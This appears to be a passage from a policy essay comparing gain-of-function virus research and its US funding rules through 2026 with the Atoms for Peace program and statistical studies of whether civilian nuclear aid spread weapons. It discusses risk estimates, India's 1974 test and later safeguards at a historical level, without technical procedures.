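Most new human diseases come from animals, so health officials who know which viruses live where can monitor the people most likely to catch them and have tests ready. PREDICT's best example of early warning is a new relative of the Ebola virus, which its researchers found in bats in Sierra Leone in 2018 before anyone had seen a human case. PREDICT gave no warning of COVID-19, but a Thai laboratory that had worked with it identified the first COVID-19 case outside China in January 2020. The training and equipment may therefore have been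 more useful than the list of viruses.

In 2021 USAID announced a successor, DEEP VZN, with $125 million over five years. Its planners hoped to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses and then work out which were the most dangerous. One of the critics' two objections was that the list would be of little use. Scientists who favour virus hunting had estimated that more than 600,000 undiscovered animal viruses might be able to infect people, and 12,000 is less than 2% of that. Three evolutionary biologists, Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen, had argued in *Nature* in 2018 that nobody could predict from such a catalogue which virus would jump to people next, and that the money should go to monitoring people for new infections.

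The other objection was that the work is dangerous. Field workers can catch a virus from a bat, or carry it from a remote cave to a city laboratory. This risk is probably modest, because hunters and farmers touch far more wild animals with far less protection. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, worried more about what would happen if the research succeeded. Once a laboratory has shown that a particular virus could cause a pandemic and has published its genome, people with the right training could make it without collecting it from an animal. Attackers could then choose from the same list of viruses that was meant to guide vaccine makers. This is the second part of the formula above, and it applies even though the virus is natural. Esvelt's objection bears mainly on the laboratory tests that rank viruses by how well they might spread among people, and much less on collecting samples or training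 local staff.

USAID ended DEEP VZN in 2023, less than two years after announcing it. *The BMJ* reported the closure that September and found that White House officials and members of Congress had warned that the work might start an outbreak. USAID said it had reassessed its priorities. The program had caused no known accident, so its closure is evidence of what officials feared but not of how large the risk was.

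### Estimates that differ by a factor of millions

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University tried to measure that size for enhanced flu viruses in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They multiplied three quantities:

- The chance that a worker catches the virus is 0.2% per laboratory per year. This comes from official records of select-agent work, which showed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at BSL-3.
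- The chance that one infected worker sets off a pandemic is between 5% and 60%, according to models of how flu spreads.
- A pandemic infects about a third of humanity and kills between 1% and 60% of those infected.

The first two give a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does such work. Including the third gives an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Most of that 700-fold range comes from not knowing how deadly the virus would be.

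Fouchier replied in the same journal, *mBio*, in 2015. He objected that the infections in the official records involved bacteria or a fungus, never a virus, and that an average BSL-3 laboratory had few of the precautions his own did. His staff worked with the virus in sealed cabinets, wore extra protection and received flu vaccine, and anyone exposed had access to antiviral drugs and isolation rooms. Accounting for each precaution, he estimated less than one pandemic every 33 billion years, a rate at least three million times lower than the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

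Almost all of this gap must come from the credit given for precautions, and the size of that credit depends on whether the precautions fail independently of each other. Disagreement about how deadly the virus is cannot explain the gap, since both figures are for the chance of a pandemic. The lack of viral infections in the records can explain little of it. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of about 0.15% a year (3 ÷ 2,044), which is only a quarter lower than 0.2%.

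If a laboratory has six precautions that each fail independently one time in ten, all six fail together one time in a million. But if a single mistake can defeat all six, and this happens one time in a thousand, the true figure is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher than the result of multiplying the six failure rates.

Such a mistake happened in 2014, when a CDC laboratory sent another federal laboratory what it believed was a mild strain of bird flu. The sample also contained H5N1, and the recipients found out when their chickens died. Nobody caught the virus, but workers who don't know that a sample is dangerous won't take the special precautions for it. Dugway made the same kind of mistake when it shipped live anthrax as dead for a decade. These cases make the figure of one in 33 billion very hard to believe, because it leaves almost no room for unforeseen errors.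 Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is still probably too high for a laboratory as careful as Fouchier's.

After the government paused funding for such work in 2014, NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. In its 2016 report of more than 1,000 pages, Gryphon mostly avoided the question on which Fouchier and his critics differed. It judged that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would happen, so it compared the risks of altered viruses with those of natural ones. It found that only a few kinds of alteration would add much to the risk, chiefly those that made a virus spread better or escape existing immunity, and that some gain-of-function work had benefits no other method could provide. These findings are useful for deciding which experiments need review, but a funder can't judge from relative risk alone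 whether the total risk is acceptable, because that also depends on how risky it is to work with the natural virus.

Flu pandemics have killed about 50 million people since 1918, or roughly 500,000 a year on average, though nearly all of them died in the first one. At the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, a laboratory would have to prevent 2,000 deaths a year to keep the offset ratio, B, below 1. That is 0.4% of the average toll, which is a demanding target but not an absurd one. At the top of the range, it would have to prevent nearly three times as many deaths as flu pandemics cause, so the work would do more harm than good whatever it discovered. On Fouchier's figures, the added harm is well under one death a year, so almost any benefit would justify the work.

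### American funding rules since 2014

The 2014 pause followed accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned, the pause covered work that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* warned in 2016 that the longer the pause lasted, the more likely it was that important work would go undone.

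The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual proposals. The new framework applied to enhanced versions of pathogens that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes that it excluded viruses found in nature "regardless of their pandemic potential", so it did not cover collecting wild viruses. Reviewers soon cleared new bird-flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier, which the public learned from a news report in *Science* in early 2019. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish its reviews before the work began.

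COVID-19 then made the specialists' dispute political. The origin of the pandemic is still disputed. A World Health Organization expert group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence leaned towards a spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had not shared. In the most recent published American assessments, the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy favour a laboratory-related origin, while several other intelligence bodies favour a natural one. Nearly all of these agencies express low confidence in their conclusions.

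Concern about US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan helped lead to a stricter policy in May 2024. The policy sent more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier draft would have, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of *The New York Times* that he gave the policy an A minus because the public still would not see details of the risky projects.

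That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH had ended its support for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and had suspended its support for all other such work. Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines for a new policy passed that summer without a policy being issued.

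The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), bars federal money for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct pathogen. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, reads the ban as covering experiments like those of 2011. That reading seems right, since those experiments aimed at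 two of the listed outcomes.

The hard cases are studies that might produce such an outcome without aiming for it. The policy bans a project if the risk of that outcome is "substantial". A project that only has the potential to produce it, defined as a "non-trivial likelihood" in experts' judgment, can still get money if a new independent board finds that it falls short of the banned category. The policy gives no number for either phrase, so a reviewer who believed Fouchier's arithmetic and one who believed Lipsitch and Inglesby's could reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal. Lipsitch said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy might turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective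 criteria. The microbiologists' society ASM objects to the breadth of the categories. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should pay for safer facilities and training rather than risk banning research that helps to treat disease.

The new procedure puts the main decision before the grant, unlike the one in 2011. Researchers must declare in writing whether a proposal falls into either category, and a false declaration can make them ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy counts hazardous information among the possible harms to society, but it only encourages journals to set up their own reviews. It also leaves gaps. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it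 involves a country, institution or person of concern. Institutions that take no federal money need not comply. Sampling wild viruses does not alter them, so a program like DEEP VZN would fall under the policy's separate rules for research abroad, not the gain-of-function ban.

For now the suspension matters more than the ban. Projects that NIH has flagged stay paused until agencies create the review board and publish guidance, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Agencies had 90 days to create the board and 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to publish the guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, 2026, still has the policy on its watchlist and advises institutions to keep checking for the guidance.

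## Atoms for Peace and the transfer of nuclear technology

Once the bird-flu teams had published their methods, they could not control who used them or for what. Atoms for Peace, by contrast, required governments that wanted American nuclear help to promise not to make weapons with it. Whether the program reduced the danger therefore depended largely on whether governments kept those promises.

### The fuel bank

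A 1946 law kept American nuclear technology secret, even from close allies. The Soviet Union and Britain built bombs anyway, and by 1953 the Soviet Union was nearly able to offer nuclear help to other countries. On December 8 of that year, Eisenhower (1953) told the United Nations in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* that the knowledge behind the bomb would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others".

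Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear stockpiles, including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to a new UN agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The plan could start without worldwide inspections, and earlier negotiations had collapsed because countries couldn't agree on those.

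Eisenhower hoped above all to slow the growth of the Soviet arsenal. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes critical of the program, describes the fear behind this aim. In 1950 American planners had estimated that by mid-1954 the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs, enough to destroy the 100 largest American cities. The United States had far more fissile material, so it could give some away and keep its lead, while giving away the same amount would slow the Soviet buildup. If Moscow refused to contribute, it would look bad in the developing world.

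Officials also wanted influence in that world and access to foreign uranium, according to the Arms Control Association. They wanted to limit the spread of weapons, too. If nuclear knowledge was going to spread anyway, the United States could at least trade its help for promises while it was still the best supplier.

These aims conflicted, because a supplier competing for friends will hesitate to impose conditions that might drive them to a rival.

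### How the program differed from the speech

The Soviet Union never accepted the disarmament half of the plan. At talks in March 1954, Soviet officials objected that the power reactors Eisenhower wanted to spread would produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs. NuclearPolicy101 concedes that they had a point. Lewis Strauss, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear program, had thought of a way to dilute the bank's material so that thieves would need a supertanker to carry off enough for one bomb. But nobody had dealt with the plutonium that would build up in the recipients' reactors.

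The United States went ahead without the Soviet Union. In August 1954 Congress allowed nuclear exports to countries that promised not to make weapons with them. The UN agency did not open until 1957 and never became a large fuel bank, so most of the help went directly from one government to another. By February 1957 the United States had negotiated 43 bilateral agreements, according to a secret progress report by the State Department and AEC (1957).

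Meanwhile the American arsenal grew from about 1,000 weapons to more than 20,000 during Eisenhower's eight years in office. The fuel bank was meant to reduce the danger from the American and Soviet arsenals, but it didn't. If Atoms for Peace reduced any danger, it must have done so through the conditions attached to the aid.

Those conditions were weaker than they looked. American policy "ordinarily" required countries to return used fuel for processing and accept inspections, but the Arms Control Association found that officials did not enforce this strictly and that other suppliers asked for even less. During negotiations over the new agency in 1956, the American delegate proposed that countries hand over their used fuel, with the plutonium in it, for safekeeping. India and the Soviet Union objected, and Washington told him to give in because it did not want to lose the agency and thought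 nuclear power, and so the plutonium problem, was at least a decade away.

The result was foreseeable. In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the AEC's main advisory committee, warned a State Department official that without effective controls even India would start making nuclear weapons once it had plutonium. In their 1957 report, the State Department and AEC wrote that India "appears determined to avoid safeguards". They also noticed a gap in their policy, which covered the diversion of fissile material that the United States supplied but not of plutonium that recipients made in American-supplied equipment. That plutonium now seemed at least as important.

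Fear of Soviet competition only partly excuses the failure to close that gap. In the same report, officials judged that Soviet offers outside the communist bloc were mostly limited to isotopes and training and posed no significant challenge. The United States could probably have insisted on more than it did, although a determined customer might still have gone to Canada or France.

### What the recipients got

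The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is usually getting the fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Civilian nuclear aid made this easier in four ways.

**Research reactors.** By early 1957, 12 countries had ordered 16 research reactors from American companies. Scientists use these reactors to make medical isotopes, test materials and train students. Any reactor that runs on uranium turns some of it into plutonium. A small training reactor makes too little to matter, but a large research reactor can make enough for a bomb or two every year.

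At first the United States limited nearly all the fuel it sent abroad to 20% enrichment, meaning that at most a fifth of the uranium was the fissile kind, uranium-235. Uranium at that level is not practical bomb material, although producing it takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The United States also offered to buy back any plutonium made from its fuel for $12 a gram. A government that wanted a bomb would have had little reason to sell, since the 8 kilograms that inspectors now treat as enough for a first bomb would have earned it only $96,000.

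The United States later dropped the 20% limit and exported research fuel enriched to 90% or more, which a government could use in a weapon without enriching it further. Iraq tried to use fuel from other suppliers in a similar way. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it planned a crash program to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor, according to *Civilian Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Bunn, 2001), a country-by-country history by a Harvard researcher. The reactor was under international inspection at the time.

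A reactor school for foreign students opened at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, in March 1955. Its courses could be useful to a weapons program even without teaching bomb design, because such a program also needs people who understand reactor physics and can handle radioactive material safely.

**Declassified information.** The United States released hundreds of nuclear studies and sponsored a large UN conference in Geneva in 1955, where French scientists shared what they knew about extracting plutonium from used fuel. The United States declassified its own extraction method, PUREX, and an old method of enriching uranium with magnets, which Iraq revived decades later. A supplier can stop delivering fuel, but it can't withdraw a published method, and neither could the bird-flu journals.

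### India

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear program, wanted foreign technology with as few conditions as possible. In May 1955 he turned down a standard American research reactor and asked for a power reactor without the usual safeguards, which he called "more or less of an insult to India's peaceful intentions". The United States refused.

Canada was more accommodating and agreed to help build a large research reactor, later named CIRUS, near Bombay. According to *Exporting Disaster*, a critical account of Canada's reactor sales, the design followed that of a Canadian reactor that had made plutonium for American weapons. Canada paid $9.5 million of the $17 million cost as foreign aid. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States contributed the heavy water, a rare form of water that this type of reactor needs to run.

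Canada's agreement with India did not require inspections, because no international inspection system existed yet. India promised the United States to use the heavy water only for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". The two governments did not agree on what "peaceful" meant. (The Arms Control Association dates the heavy-water sale to February 1955, while an American diplomat later dated the agreement to 1956.)

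CIRUS started up in 1960. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel in a plant that an American firm had helped to design and that used the declassified PUREX method. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Canadian officials had found signs by 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear device.

In 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not consider any explosion using plutonium from CIRUS peaceful, whatever its purpose. According to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, which draws on the same archive, Indian officials replied that they did not intend to build weapons but could use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave India a similar warning.

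The Indian position was less strange than it sounds today, because the United States itself carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973 of nuclear explosives for uses such as digging canals and freeing natural gas. The United States answered that nobody can tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a bomb, since the same device could be used to dig a harbour or to destroy one.

India tested its device on May 18, 1974. It reported a yield of 12 kilotons, but *The Peaceful Explosion* gives about 8 as more likely. On the day of the test, Schneider (1974) wrote to the American ambassador to India in a State Department cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, that the United States had "a problem" with the Indian government if the plutonium came from CIRUS, as he assumed. He added that India disagreed with the American reading of the contract. He had also checked Indian leaders' public statements and found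 no deception, because they had openly said they were studying peaceful explosives.

India has since admitted that it was testing a weapon design, according to a report by the arms-control analyst Joseph Cirincione that Dawn covered. India's reading of the words it had signed was defensible, but India knew before the test that both suppliers rejected it. A clear definition in the original contracts would have removed the excuse, though it might not have prevented the test.

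American intelligence also failed to watch India's nuclear program closely. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) collects the American files. In February 1972, State Department analysts correctly predicted that India would call a test peaceful and say the agreements allowed it. That August, an intelligence estimate put the chances that India had decided to test at "roughly even", when India was close to a decision. Reporting then dropped off for 20 months, and the test came as a surprise. Canada cut off almost all nuclear help afterwards, but the Soviet Union, which had tried to discourage the test, supplied fuel and equipment in its place.

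The size of the aid is a poor measure of the damage it did. The United States gave India more than $93 million in Atoms for Peace loans and grants between 1954 and 1974, but three-quarters of it went to a power station at Tarapur that was under safeguards and did not supply the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. The dangerous help cost much less and consisted mainly of a shipment of heavy water and a publicly available method for extracting plutonium.

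India might have built a bomb without foreign aid, only later. It built Dhruva, a bigger reactor of the same general type as CIRUS, largely by itself, but Dhruva didn't start up until 1985, 25 years after CIRUS. Engineers who had never worked on CIRUS might have needed even longer. Foreign aid therefore probably brought the Indian bomb forward by a decade or more, mostly through Canada's reactor. American aid contributed less, since India later obtained heavy water secretly from Norway and elsewhere.

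### Israel, Pakistan and Iran

The Arms Control Association names Israel and Pakistan alongside India as countries that diverted American nuclear aid to military use, but Bunn's case histories point mostly to other sources. The difference matters because a supplier can at least try to detect a government diverting a reactor or a shipment in breach of a promise, while there may be nothing to detect when a trained engineer changes jobs.

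Israel got its plutonium from a reactor and an extraction plant at Dimona that France had supplied without safeguards, supposedly for civilian purposes. Norway provided the heavy water on a promise of peaceful use, which Israel broke. American visitors in the 1960s did not detect the work on weapons. The best-known claim of diversion from the United States is that Israel stole about 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from an American plant, but Bunn thinks it is probably false. Israel also had a small American research reactor, but there is no good evidence that the reactor supplied material for weapons.

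Pakistan made its bomb material with centrifuges, using designs stolen from a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. China also helped, possibly with a weapon design. Atoms for Peace had little to do with the theft. The United States contributed mostly by training people, including Munir Ahmad Khan, who studied at Argonne and ran Pakistan's atomic energy commission from 1972.

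Iran received American help under the Shah, including a research reactor in Tehran that started up in 1967. International inspectors learned in 2003 that Iran had secretly used it to make a tiny amount of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. The reactor was more useful to Iran in 2010, when it justified enriching uranium to nearly 20% by saying the reactor needed fuel. Enriching to that level is most of the technical work of reaching weapons grade. Iran got the centrifuges elsewhere, from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had taken the Urenco designs. Iran later enriched to 60%, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

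Bunn judged in 2001 that Iran's civilian program had trained people for weapons work and provided cover for buying equipment. These effects are harder to measure than stolen uranium, and they are harder to blame on one supplier because Germany, Russia and China also helped Iran.

### "Little Atomic Energy Commissions"

In a footnote, Bunn reports the political scientist James Walsh's suggestion that Atoms for Peace may have affected proliferation most through "the spread of little Atomic Energy Commissions, many of which became bomb advocates".

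In this account, a government sets up an agency to receive nuclear aid, with a budget, trained staff and access to the country's leaders. If the leaders later consider building a bomb, they ask this agency for advice, because nobody else knows enough to give it. The agency would also get the money for the project, so it has a reason to favor it. In the formula, aid would therefore raise both N, the number of governments able to make a bomb, and p, the chance that each of them will try.

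India's case partly supports this. In October 1964, shortly after China's first nuclear test, Bhabha said on the radio that a ten-kiloton bomb would cost only about $350,000. He took the figure from American estimates for peaceful explosions, and it left out the reactors and extraction plants that India would need. But India had founded its atomic energy commission in 1948, before Atoms for Peace, so the program could have strengthened the commission but not created it.

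Pakistan fits better in timing, since it set up its commission after Eisenhower's speech, but there a politician chose his expert, which is nearly the reverse of what Walsh described. In 1965 Munir Khan urged the country's president to seek a bomb, without success. Ishrat Usmani, who chaired the commission at the time, opposed the idea. In 1972 a new leader who wanted the bomb, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, replaced Usmani with Khan.

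In Sweden, American aid even reduced support for the bomb. Swedish industry had been developing heavy-water reactors that could produce both electricity and material for weapons. When the United States offered a different type of reactor, with fuel under safeguards, industry lost interest in the heavy-water type, which then had no civilian purpose. Sweden gave up its weapons work by the mid-1960s, mainly for lack of political support. Walsh's mechanism is plausible, but these cases suggest that its effect depends on the kind of technology offered and on what a country's leaders already want.

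### Repairs to the system

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. At first it inspected only the equipment and material that governments had agreed to submit. American officials knew this was a weak safeguard. Congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 established that the agency would probably detect a diversion only some time after it happened, according to NuclearPolicy101.

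The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, went much further. Members without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material, wherever it came from. They must also give up all nuclear explosives, so a "peaceful" test like India's would break the treaty. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and some people now want to copy this bargain for AI. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

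The Arms Control Association credits the system that grew out of Atoms for Peace with stopping military diversions in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan is the most useful comparison because it had American heavy water and a Canadian reactor similar to India's. In the 1970s, inspectors found strong evidence that Taiwan was planning to divert material. Under intense American pressure, it took apart its extraction equipment and sent its separated plutonium to the United States. Taiwan tried again in 1987, and the United States stopped that attempt too.

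India, with much the same equipment, built a bomb. Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence and India did not, which suggests that inspections work best when somebody has the power and the will to act on what inspectors find. (This also makes it hard to say how much of Taiwan's restraint belongs to Atoms for Peace and how much to the American alliance. Political scientists have tried to answer such questions with data from many countries.)

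Inspectors also had to get better at finding what governments hide. Iraq belonged to the treaty and still concealed large facilities. It even sent nationals to work at the IAEA and learn its methods. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but accepting it is voluntary.

The Indian test led directly to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven exporting countries began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common conditions, so that buyers could not turn to the least demanding seller. The group published its rules in 1978, and in 1992 it made inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities a general condition of supply. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, it exempted India from this condition. Canada supported readmitting India to nuclear trade, even though a reactor it had supplied made the plutonium for the Indian test.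 The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada questioned whether the group's most powerful members still put non-proliferation ahead of political and commercial gain.

Reactor fuel took longest to fix. In 1978 the United States started a program to redesign research reactors to run on uranium enriched to less than 20%, roughly the limit it had set for most exports in 1957 and then abandoned.

By the mid-2020s, the American program and its partners had converted or confirmed the closure of more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants. The United States and Russia also took back much of the fuel they had sent abroad. In 2002 they removed 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a research institute near Belgrade, where Yugoslavia had once worked on a bomb.

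The remaining reactors will be harder to convert. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies counted 74 civilian research reactors that still used highly enriched uranium or planned to, more of them in Russia than anywhere else. Several of the most powerful American and European ones need a denser fuel that is still in development, and some will probably not convert until the 2030s. New reactors have also been designed to use highly enriched uranium. In 2004 Germany opened a research reactor in Munich that ran on weapons-grade fuel, despite American objections. The US Department of Energy is now backing an experimental reactor in Idaho that would need more than 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Critics worry less about theft in Idaho than about other governments asking for the same fuel.

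## Whether civilian nuclear aid caused weapons to spread

India used civilian nuclear aid to build a bomb, Taiwan received aid but never built one, and dozens of other countries accepted aid without trying to. Political scientists have compared these countries to find out whether aid generally makes weapons more likely. They disagree, partly because they count different kinds of aid and partly because so few countries have ever tried to build a bomb.

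### Counting agreements

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) reached the most pessimistic conclusion, that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. He included help that suppliers regard as harmless, such as training scientists. His evidence was more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed from 1950 to 2000.

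Fuhrmann had already set out the method and an early version of the results in his 2008 doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*. For every country and year, he counted all the agreements signed so far that entitled the country to nuclear technology, material or knowledge. He kept old agreements in the count because nobody can take back training. He then estimated how this running total affected a country's chances of starting a weapons program or acquiring a bomb that year, allowing for its wealth, industry, military disputes, alliances and form of government.

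Each additional agreement went with an 11% or 12% higher yearly chance of starting a weapons program, and an 8% or 12% higher chance of acquiring a weapon. There are two figures for each result because scholars date weapons programs differently, and Fuhrmann ran the analysis with two lists of dates. Argentina, for example, had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year its military program began and the start year given in the more commonly used list. Fuhrmann calculated that the eight added agreements raised Argentina's yearly chance of starting a program by 88% (8 × 11%). In this type of model the increases multiply, so the rise should be about 130%.

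Other factors mattered more than civilian nuclear aid. A country in a long-running rivalry was almost ten times as likely to start a weapons program in a given year as a similar country with no such rivalry.

Fuhrmann's explanation, which is close to Walsh's account of atomic energy commissions, is that aid changes what a government wants as well as what it can do. South African officials later said that their bomb "came out of South Africa's technological can-do mentality", a mentality that Fuhrmann traces to American help. But South Africa had other reasons to want a bomb, since it was becoming isolated and worried about Cuban troops in Angola.

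The lack of a security threat also helps explain why so many recipients never tried to build a bomb. By 2000 Luxembourg had signed 63 agreements and India only 39, but Luxembourg had no enemy to build a bomb against, while India had fought wars with China and Pakistan.

(Luxembourg's total also shows how crude the measure is. It presumably includes agreements made through European bodies, and it gives an exchange of students the same weight as a large reactor. More than twenty countries in the data signed agreements about nuclear power and never began building a power station.)

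The size of the effect depends heavily on which other factors the model includes. With none included, each agreement is associated with a rise of only about 2% in the yearly chance of starting a program. The figure reaches 11% only after Fuhrmann controls for wealth, rivalry and other factors. That adjustment is reasonable, because many of the countries with the most agreements were rich, safe and uninterested in a bomb. But the 11% figure is reliable only if the estimates for all the other factors are too.

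Those estimates rest on very few cases. By one of the two lists, 13 countries started weapons programs between 1950 and 2000, and Fuhrmann's main model uses them to estimate the effects of 12 factors at once. A common rule of thumb is about ten cases per factor. The model of who acquired a bomb is based on only seven successes, and its estimate that having an industrial base raises the yearly chance by 16,200% is too large to take literally. The 11% can't hold across the whole range either, since it would make Germany, with 171 agreements, tens of millions of times as likely to start a program as an otherwise identical country with none.

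### Countries that already wanted a bomb

A government that has secretly decided to build a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training. The aid may then arrive before the weapons program's official starting date and look like its cause, even though the decision came first. This reverse causation is hard to rule out when governments hide their decisions.

Whether Iraq's nuclear aid came before its weapons program depends on which start date is used for the program. France agreed to nuclear cooperation with Iraq in 1974, and Italy did so in 1975. One of Fuhrmann's lists puts the start of the weapons program in 1982, after both agreements, while the other puts it in 1973, before them.

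The way suppliers chose recipients also makes it hard to tell whether aid caused weapons to spread. Fuhrmann's dissertation found that governments gave nuclear help mainly to allies and to the enemies of their enemies. A country with a dangerous neighbour may therefore both attract aid and want a bomb, even if the aid did not make it want one. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found very little support for the rival idea that norms against spreading weapons guided suppliers. Countries already pursuing weapons were more likely than others to receive nuclear technology.

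Fuhrmann tried to address reverse causation by estimating two equations together, one predicting how many aid agreements a country had and the other predicting whether it was pursuing a bomb. This works only if some predictors of aid are otherwise unrelated to the pursuit of weapons. The price of oil plausibly qualifies, because expensive oil makes nuclear power more attractive and has little other connection with bombs. But Fuhrmann's equation for aid also relied on whether a country was a superpower's rival, whether it had uranium and nuclear engineers, and whether it had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each of these could easily affect a government's interest in a bomb directly. The link between aid and weapons remained in this test, but because of these predictors, the result is only weak evidence against reverse causation.

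### Plutonium plants and power stations

The journal that published Fuhrmann's article printed responses to it the next year in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, an exchange by Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010). One respondent, Matthew Kroenig, had argued more narrowly in his own research that it is "sensitive" assistance that helps countries get the bomb, meaning help designing a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

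Kroenig identified 12 countries that had received sensitive help since 1950 and found them more likely to acquire a bomb, but he found no such effect from ordinary civilian aid. When Fuhrmann added Kroenig's measure to his own model, the recipients of sensitive help were roughly six to eight times as likely to acquire a weapon in a given year, and he still found an effect from ordinary agreements. In measuring ordinary aid, Kroenig recorded only whether a country had ever had help with a reactor, while Fuhrmann counted every agreement.

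Kroenig's finding is partly true by definition, because help with designing a bomb is help with getting one. Reverse causation is also likely. France helped Israel build its reactor and plutonium plant from 1958 to 1965, and the two lists date the start of Israel's weapons program to 1958 and 1955, so French help can hardly have given Israel the idea. Reverse causation is a much weaker objection to the claim that the help worked, because a government that already wants a bomb will probably get one sooner if it is given a plutonium plant. Fuhrmann's results fit this, since he found no reliable sign that sensitive help made countries start programs.

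A 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow linked the IAEA's technical help with the fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel) to a greater likelihood of pursuing or acquiring weapons, according to a summary by Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. Such an effect would be awkward for the agency, which also inspects nuclear programs. But a government planning a bomb would ask for this kind of help, and the agency's projects are small compared with a national power program. The link may therefore reflect what governments already wanted more than any effect of the aid.

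Miller's own study, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, first published in 2017, reached the most reassuring conclusion. He ignored agreements and looked at whether a country had a nuclear power station operating or under construction. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had one and never pursued a bomb. Only five countries began a power program before a weapons program: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Miller also ran nine statistical models with different measures of nuclear power and different controls. Nuclear power was associated with a lower chance of starting a weapons program in seven of them, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine.

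Miller argues that although a power program makes a bomb technically easier to build, it also makes one politically harder, because foreign governments watch power programs closely and can cut off their fuel. The United States sanctioned countries pursuing weapons in 29% of the years when they had a power program and 9% of the years when they did not. At a 1977 meeting in Taiwan on American demands, most officials thought Taiwan had to give in because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

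The evidence on detection is more mixed. Miller used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were pursuing weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons program 15% of the time when the country had a nuclear power program and 52% of the time when it did not. But they overestimated it 48% of the time when there was a power program and 15% of the time when there was not, so they were not significantly more accurate for countries with power programs. American analysts seem to have been more suspicious of these countries without being much better informed. Suspicion can still be useful. In 1983 the CIA found no weapons program in Iraq and thought that a future one would depend on a foreign reactor, while Iraq was acquiring enrichment technology largely in secret.

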